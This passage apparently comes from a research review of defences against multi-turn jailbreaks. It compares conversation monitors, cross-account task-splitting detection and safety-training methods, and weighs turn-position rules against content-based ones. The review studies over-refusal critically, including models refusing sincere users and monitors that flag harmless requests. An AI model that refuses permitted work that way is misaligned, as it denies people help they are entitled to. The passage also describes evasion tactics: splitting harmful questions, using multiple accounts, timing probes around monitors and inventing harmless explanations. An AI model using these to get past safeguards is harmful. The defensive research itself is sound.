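A running score built from separate flags still can't detect a sequence in which no message triggers a flag. A monitor that reads the messages together could in principle detect it, but early attempts gave poor results. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) tested two monitors on harmful requests written in a simple code and split over several messages. The monitors were NeMo Guardrails, an existing toolkit, and a judge the researchers built. Each ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with or without access to the earlier messages.

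| Monitor | Attacks missed, no history | Attacks missed, with history | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmless inputs with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

With the weaker model, access to the history made both monitors miss more attacks. NeMo on GPT-4 missed no attacks, but only because it flagged nearly everything. The GPT-4 judge did much better but still flagged over a third of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse. The harmless inputs were also in code, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chat, and the models are long out of date.

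Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, trained a small monitor on 2,177 attack dialogues. Human annotators had recorded whether each turn showed harmful intent, what kind of harm it involved and how severe it was, from 0 to 10. They knew the attacker's goal from the start, so they may have seen intent in early turns that nobody could have recognised at the time. A monitor trained on such labels might learn to flag ordinary opening questions.

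When the monitor detected a risk, it added a warning to the user's message and let the chatbot decide what to do. Average attack success against GPT-4.1 fell from 83.3% to 40.7%. Success fell from 88% to 18% for an attack that escalates gradually from an innocent opening, but only from 100% to 90% for one that several AI agents plan and adapt.

Kuo and colleagues don't report how often the monitor warned about sincere conversations. With the monitor, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, a larger drop than with any of the five other monitors they tried. Unnecessary warnings on ordinary questions could be one reason.

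*TRACE* reports the best balance so far between stopping attacks and answering sensitive questions. Its method trains the chatbot to rate the conversation on a five-point scale before each reply. The chatbot answers normally at the two benign levels, gives a cautious, limited answer at the middle level, where the conversation is heading in a harmful direction, and declines at the top two. A limited answer suits uncertain evidence. If one flag means a 23% chance of probing, closing the conversation is excessive, but leaving out a dangerous detail may be reasonable.

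Training reduced the success rate across seven types of automated attack on a small Llama model from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best alternative tested. The trained model also gave full answers to 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, compared with 93.0% before training, while the best alternative answered only 53.1%. But these were single prompts, and *TRACE* doesn't report how often the model becomes cautious with a sincere user who discusses a sensitive subject for ten turns, which is the false positive rate that matters most here.

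More context doesn't always help, even with newer monitors. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four monitors based on language models, first on whole conversations and then on only the last five turns. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | Whole conversation | Last five turns |
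|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four did better with the whole conversation. The researchers think harmless text dilutes the signs of an attack, which fits *LongGuard*'s results. A five-turn window also has a weakness, because an attacker can spread the attack over more than five turns.

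Researchers at the security company Highflame propose a small network that reads each turn once and updates a compact memory of the conversation. It scored 0.84 and caught 83% of attacks. Conversation length may explain part of that result, because the attacks in the test had a median of 7 turns and the harmless conversations a median of 4. A monitor with a memory could score higher by treating longer conversations as more suspicious.

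Results for the same family of monitors also vary widely between tests. In the *DeepContext* test, Qwen3Guard caught 36% of attacks. Mishra and colleagues tested a smaller version on 972 three-turn conversations, and it ranked an attack above a harmless conversation 99.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for their own trained monitor and 69.5% for Llama Guard 3. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

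Most of these tests contain far more attacks than real traffic does, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in real use. The last column of the next table shows how many alarms would be correct if 1% of conversations were attacks. The false positive rate for *DeepContext* is calculated from its other results. The monitors were evaluated on different tests, so the table can't be used to rank them.

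| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Alarms that would be right at 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corll's word patterns | 90.8% | 1.2% | 43% |
| GPT-4 judge, harmless inputs | 100% | 2.1% | 32% |
| GPT-4 judge, harmless inputs with alarming words | 100% | 35.7% | 3% |
| *DeepContext* | 83% | about 3.5% | 19% |
| *SafeDream* | 88.7% | 7.9% | 10% |

In every row, most alarms would be false. These monitors could help a company decide which conversations to examine more closely, but none is accurate enough to ban people automatically.

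Rereading the whole conversation at every turn also takes more computation. Over 50 turns of equal length, a monitor that does this processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns of text. One that reads each turn once processes 50, and one that reads the last five turns each time processes 240. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the gap. Albrethsen and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds per turn for their network and between 43 and 317 milliseconds for the monitors based on language models, though elsewhere they report 1,430 milliseconds for one of these monitors. The method in *TRACE* adds an average of 251 tokens of reasoning to each turn of a harmless conversation and 521 to each turn of an attack.

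A company could save most of this cost by running a cheap monitor on every message and the expensive one only after a flag. That would still miss attacks in which no single message looks suspicious, unless the expensive monitor also checked some unflagged conversations.

### Carrying information between conversations

Even a perfect monitor would miss a task split across several conversations if it read only one of them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of them correctly, mostly because it refused. When an attacker divided each question into separate, harmless-looking ones and a weaker model combined the replies, the success rate was 45% to 51%. Guessing accounts for part of this large increase.

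Brown and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each account's recent requests and replies, and judging them together. This would also catch someone who retries a refused request in a new conversation. OpenAI's safety summaries already carry some information from one conversation to the next, though only about self-harm and harm to others.

The problem with counting flags is worse at this scale. With a 2% false positive rate, a sincere person who sends 1,000 messages a year would collect about 20 false flags. Flags therefore need to expire or count toward a score that falls with sincere use. The company must also store sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong. If several people share an account, one person's requests could affect how the chatbot treats another.

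Attackers can get around account records by using several accounts, as they could with the session limit in Gandalf. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this without knowing who sent each request. Its system compares each new request with earlier requests from all users and looks for groups that seem to serve the same harmful goal. A second comparison is meant to avoid mistaking people who merely ask about similar subjects for a coordinated attacker.

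In a simulated stream of requests, the system detected more than 76% of harmful goals with a false positive rate below 0.2%. It needs only a light computation for each request and a search through stored ones. If the false positive rate applies to each request, though, a company that handles 100 million requests a day could wrongly flag up to 200,000 of them.

The system is less intrusive without names because it doesn't build a file on any person. But without names it also has to retain and compare everyone's requests, which is more intrusive. A person it flags may also find the decision hard to contest, because the evidence may include questions that strangers asked.

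### Whether turn position should count

The best argument for weighting monitoring by turn position is that reviewers can read only a small share of conversations. A company might therefore direct them to the turns where people are most likely to test boundaries or the model is most likely to fail.

However, a message's position is weak evidence of whether the user is probing. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged first messages only about a quarter more often than later ones. By the middle estimate, first flags were roughly four times as common per message at turn 1 as afterwards. A single flag is stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of probing by 30 in the invented example. Even a factor of four would justify a stricter threshold at turn 1, rather than at a later turn where people supposedly change.

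The argument from weak points is better. The small models tested by Salmani and Lewis failed far more often at turn 6 than at turn 1. If reviewers had time for only one of two identical flagged requests, one at turn 1 and one at turn 6, the later one would deserve priority because the model is more likely to have answered it. But the company can also check the reply to see whether the model answered. Salmani and Lewis recommend assessing risk across turns and intervening more strongly when a harmful aim persists, both of which depend on the conversation's content rather than the turn number.

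Turn position can look much more useful in a test than it is. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, an existing set of 1,800 conversations, and found that every gradual attack had three user messages and every other conversation had one, so a monitor that only counted messages would get a perfect score. Mishra and colleagues built a new test in which attacks and harmless conversations all have eight turns and cover the same topics. On that test, a simple weighted sum of three warning signs (drift from the opening topic, the build-up of sensitive information and a decline in refusals) did little better than chance.

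Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, found a similar problem in 7,525 automated attacks. They trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones by how the conversation moved between topics. The classifiers ranked a successful attack above a failed one 99.1% of the time, but almost entirely because of length. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When the classifiers used only the first six turns of conversations at least that long, the figure fell to between 65% and 70%, where 50% is chance. A rule that treated length as a danger sign would therefore have rated the failed attacks as more dangerous than the successful ones. The study doesn't compare attackers with sincere users, whose conversations could differ in length for other reasons.

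Content separates attacks from harmless conversations better than turn position does. In *TRACE*, the model detected signs of manipulation in 4% of attacks at turn 1 and 85% at turn 7, while the rate in harmless conversations stayed near zero at every turn. A monitor that can recognise these signs doesn't need the turn number. Relying on the turn number instead would mean treating attackers and harmless users at turn 7 alike.

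A stricter threshold at later turns would mostly affect people who have long, sincere conversations. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of sincere messages up to turn 10 and 5% after that. The chance of at least one false flag in a 50-turn conversation would be 90%, compared with 64% if the rate stayed at 2%. The people affected could include programmers, novelists and people in distress, who may have good reasons to keep talking.

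Probers can also adapt to a rule based on position once they know it. If a company checks turns 3 and 4 most closely, probers can ask at turn 1 or wait until turn 5. They can also start a new conversation, which resets the turn number. Adapting to a monitor that judges content is harder, because probers have to change what they ask for or how they ask for it.

Position is more useful for deciding when to run a check that takes a lot of compute. Rereading a 50-turn conversation every fifth turn instead of every turn means processing 275 turns of text rather than 1,275, but it can delay detection by up to four turns. Choosing the turns at random would make the schedule harder to exploit. It would also give the company an unbiased sample of probing at each turn, whereas a company that checked mainly at turn 3 would find most of its probers there because that is where it looked.

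## Should safety training give more weight to later turns?

Experiments so far favour training models to use what the user has already written, at whatever turn a request arrives, over training them to be more careful late in a conversation. Under some assumptions, most of the harm does occur in later turns, but extra caution based on the turn number would also affect people who are explaining a harmless purpose.

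### Why refusal examples are mostly short

Refusal training usually starts with examples to imitate. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model learned partly from demonstrations of correct refusals. Developers may then train a model to prefer a safe reply over an unsafe one to the same request. They may also use reinforcement learning, which lets the model write its own replies and rewards the good ones.

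The safety examples in published training recipes are mostly single prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used about 4,000 safety examples, drawn from collections of harmful prompts, but 822,000 examples of using software tools in multi-turn conversations.

Another common source is WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised prompts introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using WildJailbreak's harmful prompts for reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model. The 2,000 disguised harmful prompts that *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) measured were short, with a median length of 126 tokens, about one paragraph, and a maximum of 614.

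*AM3Safety* (2026), which deals with models that also handle images, describes the cost of labelling dialogues by hand as prohibitive because they are longer and more of them are needed. Recorded conversations also go out of date, because a reply at turn 6 depends on the model's five earlier replies, and a newly trained model would have written different ones.

The largest companies now test their models on longer conversations, where results can differ from those on single prompts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor even when the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Neither result shows how much of the training data was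 multi-turn.

Safety training on short examples may leave models vulnerable to attacks that build over several turns. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a reply. The model learns to open with a refusal, but if it opens by agreeing, it continues much as it would have without safety training. An attacker can use earlier turns to make agreement the natural way to begin.

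### Three different proposals

The simplest change is to add long conversations to the training data so that it covers the situations where the model now fails.

A developer could instead make mistakes at later turns count for more. If L(t) is the model's training error at turn t, training would minimise

w(1) × L(1) + w(2) × L(2) + w(3) × L(3) + …,

with larger weights w for later turns.

Training a model to use context means teaching it that the right reply to a question can depend on the earlier conversation, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT in May 2026. This training doesn't involve turn numbers.

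In practice, these changes overlap. *TRACE*, the method that rates a conversation before each reply, splits every training conversation into one example per turn. A ten-turn conversation therefore gives ten examples, half of them from turn 6 or later, so adding long conversations can shift training towards later turns even if every example has the same weight.

Safety training on long conversations could also teach a model to treat length as a sign of danger, if every long conversation in the data were an attack. Ma and colleagues avoided this by matching harmless conversations to the attacks in length and form. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a similar problem with short prompts. Its safety data paired short task requests almost only with refusals, so the researchers added harmless short requests.

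### Where unsafe replies do most harm

Training effort should go where it prevents the most harm. The expected harm at a given turn is

share of traffic × share of requests that are harmful × failure rate × severity.

Suppose 40% of all requests come at turn 1 and 20% come at turn 6 or later. In both groups, 5% of requests are harmful and equally severe, but the model responds unsafely to 2% of the harmful requests at turn 1 and 15% of those at the later turns. Out of 10,000 requests, turn 1 produces 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 4 unsafe replies, and the later turns produce 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 15, which is 3.75 times as many from half the traffic.

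The table shows how two changes to these invented numbers reverse the answer.

| Assumption | Turn 1 | Turns 6 onward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of requests harmful in both groups | 4 unsafe replies | 15 unsafe replies |
| 10% harmful at turn 1, 1% later | 8 unsafe replies | 3 unsafe replies |
| As in the first row, but late failures come five to a conversation | 4 conversations affected | 3 conversations affected |

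The reversal in the second row would happen in practice only if harmful requests were more than 3.75 times as common at turn 1 as at later turns. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, flags were about 1.2 times as common at turn 1, which would leave the later turns well ahead. But most conversations in that log ended after one turn, so later turns may have less traffic than in the example.

Repeated failures could matter more, since a model that gives one unsafe reply may rarely recover. Later unsafe replies may add a great deal of harm if each supplies another step of a dangerous procedure, but they add little if they only repeat what the first one revealed.

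The best turns to target in training may also be earlier than the turns where most failures occur. If a model starts giving unsafe replies at turn 3 and continues until turn 10, most of those replies come late, but a better reply at turn 3 might have prevented all of them.

### What the training experiments found

Three groups of researchers trained the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in different ways and tested it on multi-turn attacks.

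Ma and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, had a model state the user's apparent intent and choose whether to comply or refuse before each reply. They trained it with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmless conversations and attacks of five kinds, and rewarded it only for the final turn. In one version, a rule checked whether the model chose to refuse in attacks and comply in harmless conversations. The rule also required a reply, because the model could otherwise have earned the reward by choosing to refuse and writing nothing. In the other, a separate model judged the reply.

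The reasoning-based *TRACE* used 4,000 attack conversations and 3,000 harmless ones, 2,400 on ordinary subjects and 600 on sensitive subjects. Another model labelled each turn, so the early turns of an attack could count as harmless.

A different method, also called *TRACE* (Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure), used only 400 single-turn examples. It compares the model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. Training gives more weight to the parts of a safe reply that are much more likely under the original model than under the copy, and to the words leading up to them. It also makes selected parts of unsafe replies less likely, along with probable substitutes.

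The table shows results before and after training. "Human attacks" are from the MHJ dataset, and the last column covers harmless prompts that sound alarming. The studies used different attacks and judges, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Safety examples | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Human attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Multi-turn, final turn rewarded | 40% → 7–10% | 62% → 29–42% | 10% → 20–22% |
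| *TRACE*, reasoning | Multi-turn, every turn labelled | 75% → 15% | not given | 7% → 6% (not fully answered) |
| *TRACE*, contrastive erasure | 400 single-turn | 60% → 27% | 68% → 23% | 5% → 17% |

All three methods made multi-turn attacks much less successful, including attacks unlike those in training. Neither of the two models tested on human attacks had seen them in training. *TRACE*, the reasoning-based method, also reduced the success rates of two unfamiliar types of automated attack, from 81% to 20% and from 48% to 19%. However, Ma and colleagues replayed fixed scripts, and an attacker who adapted to the new model might succeed more often.

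Alongside these gains, scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell by about two percentage points at most. With Ma and colleagues' method, the Llama model's conversation quality score fell from 6.2 out of 10 to between 5.2 and 5.9, but another small model, Qwen3 8B, improved.

The single-turn result weakens the case for relying on long examples. Ordinary imitation of the same 400 examples left average attack success at 60%, no better than before training, so the training method made the difference. The paper also gives a condition under which short examples are enough. For example, if moving a harmful request from a single prompt into a long conversation can change the chance of an unsafe next word by at most a factor of two, both before and after training, then training must cut that chance on the single prompt by more than a factor of four (2 × 2) to guarantee an improvement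 in the conversation. The guarantee covers only conversations whose harmful aim resembles one in the training examples.

### Does the last turn deserve more weight?

Ma and colleagues came closest to testing turn weighting directly. When they spread the reward over every turn instead of only the last, the model became less safe, though it also refused fewer harmless requests. They argue that easy early turns dominate such a reward and push the model towards complying with everything.

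This supports concentrating on the turn that matters, but the harmful request always came last in these attacks, so the experiment can't show whether later turns deserve more weight when harmful requests arrive throughout a conversation. The spread-out reward also depended on the outcome of the whole conversation, so a harmless opening could be rewarded or penalized for a choice made several turns later.

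The reasoning-based *TRACE* trained on every turn and still worked well, probably because each turn had its own label. During attacks, the trained model answered normally at 97% of first turns and declined at 76% of seventh turns. It learned to become more cautious as evidence accumulated, even though training gave late turns no extra weight. It also resisted single-turn attacks better. When an automated attacker had ten attempts, its success rate fell from 91% before training to 38% after, which suggests that learning to judge intent helps at turn 1 too.

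More precise labels also help monitors that are separate from the chatbot. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which covers chatbots designed as companions, compared training a monitor on conversations labelled unsafe as a whole with placing the unsafe label at the first offending turn. With the same number of training examples, the second method reduced false positives from 45.9% to 27.1%. That rate is still high, but the drop shows how labelling a whole conversation unsafe can teach a model to flag the harmless part.

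### When a user explains a harmless purpose

The refusal tests in the table use single prompts, so they can't detect a model that becomes too cautious at turn 4. *Useless but Safe?* is more relevant, because many of its simulated users explain their harmless purpose after an unhelpful first reply. Each user has a checklist of about 18 pieces of information they need, which excludes items that could help someone cause harm.

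Conversations averaged four turns. In some, the user explained the purpose or asked again with that purpose in mind. In others, the user only pushed back, reworded the question or made remarks such as "I see, okay." The table gives results for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Needs met, no explanation | Needs met, with explanation | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
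| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% | 53% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50% | 75% | 9% | 65% |

Users' explanations made every model more useful, so a model that became stricter at each turn would lose that benefit. Thirteen of the 14 models met nearly as many of the user's needs, or more, when the user explained over several turns as when the user gave the purpose at the start. This comparison favours longer conversations, because the study counts anything useful in any reply and a single prompt gets only one reply.

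The increase in harmful replies varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more helpful with few additional harmful replies, while Qwen3-Next-80B gave at least one harmful reply in almost two thirds of conversations. The last column covers several replies and the one before it covers only the first, so some increase would occur by chance. The explanations did not cause all of the increase either, since Qwen3-Next-80B's average score for the worst reply in a conversation, from 1 (harmless) to 5, rose from 1.5 to 3.3 without any explanation and to 3.9 with one.

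With explanations, conversations that opened with a flat refusal ended up with about the same harm score as those that opened with a helpful answer. So training a model to refuse more firmly at turn 1 would not necessarily make it safer later.

How the user explained also mattered. When users plainly stated their purpose, the model's reply met 16.4 percentage points more of their needs than its average reply. Asking the question again in light of that purpose added 14.9 points, but raised the harm score more than twice as much. Replies to pushback were 7.1 points less useful than average and no safer. Users annoyed by a refusal may therefore get less help than those who calmly explain, even if their purpose is just as harmless.

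### Weighing context both ways

The main objection to extra caution in later turns is that people can clarify a refused request only at turn 2 or later. If training penalises unsafe replies more heavily at those turns and does nothing about needless refusals, the model may learn to refuse whenever a conversation gets long.

The invented numbers from earlier illustrate the trade-off. Of the 2,000 late requests, 100 are harmful and 1,900 are sincere. Cutting the late failure rate from 15% to 5% would prevent 10 unsafe replies. Suppose 5% of the sincere requests (95) sound alarming, and the training makes the model refuse another 10% of those, about the increase Ma and colleagues measured on Llama. The model would then refuse nine or ten more sincere requests, roughly one for each unsafe reply prevented. That may be worthwhile for questions about weapons but not for swearing in a story.

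Context can lower suspicion as well as raise it. The reasoning-based *TRACE*, for example, makes the model score both a harmless and a harmful reading of the conversation before it replies. A developer who weights later turns more heavily can give needless refusals the same extra weight as unsafe replies.

The training data must also contain harmless conversations that look suspicious. *WildTeaming at Scale* found that training only on harmful examples led to exaggerated refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) added one harmless prompt that resembled a jailbreak for every harmful one. Refusals of these harmless prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51% on an 8-billion-parameter model, while attack success rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. The equivalent for later turns would be long conversations in which someone is refused, explains honestly and should then get an answer.

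A prober can invent an explanation, like the hacker who told Gemini about a capture-the-flag contest. A model usually can't check an explanation, so it should count for less when the requested detail is more dangerous. The checklists in *Useless but Safe?* contain only information that should be safe to give, which suggests that a model can still help under this rule. In the benchmark's example, a marketing student who asks how people impersonate a celebrity online can learn how parody accounts work without getting instructions for deceiving fans.

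To test turn weighting properly, researchers would train several copies of a model on the same conversations and change only how much weight each turn gets. The conversations would need harmful and sincere requests at every turn, from both users who explain themselves honestly and users who lie. Researchers could then compare unsafe replies and needless refusals turn by turn to see whether giving later turns more weight improves the model's judgment or only makes it refuse more.
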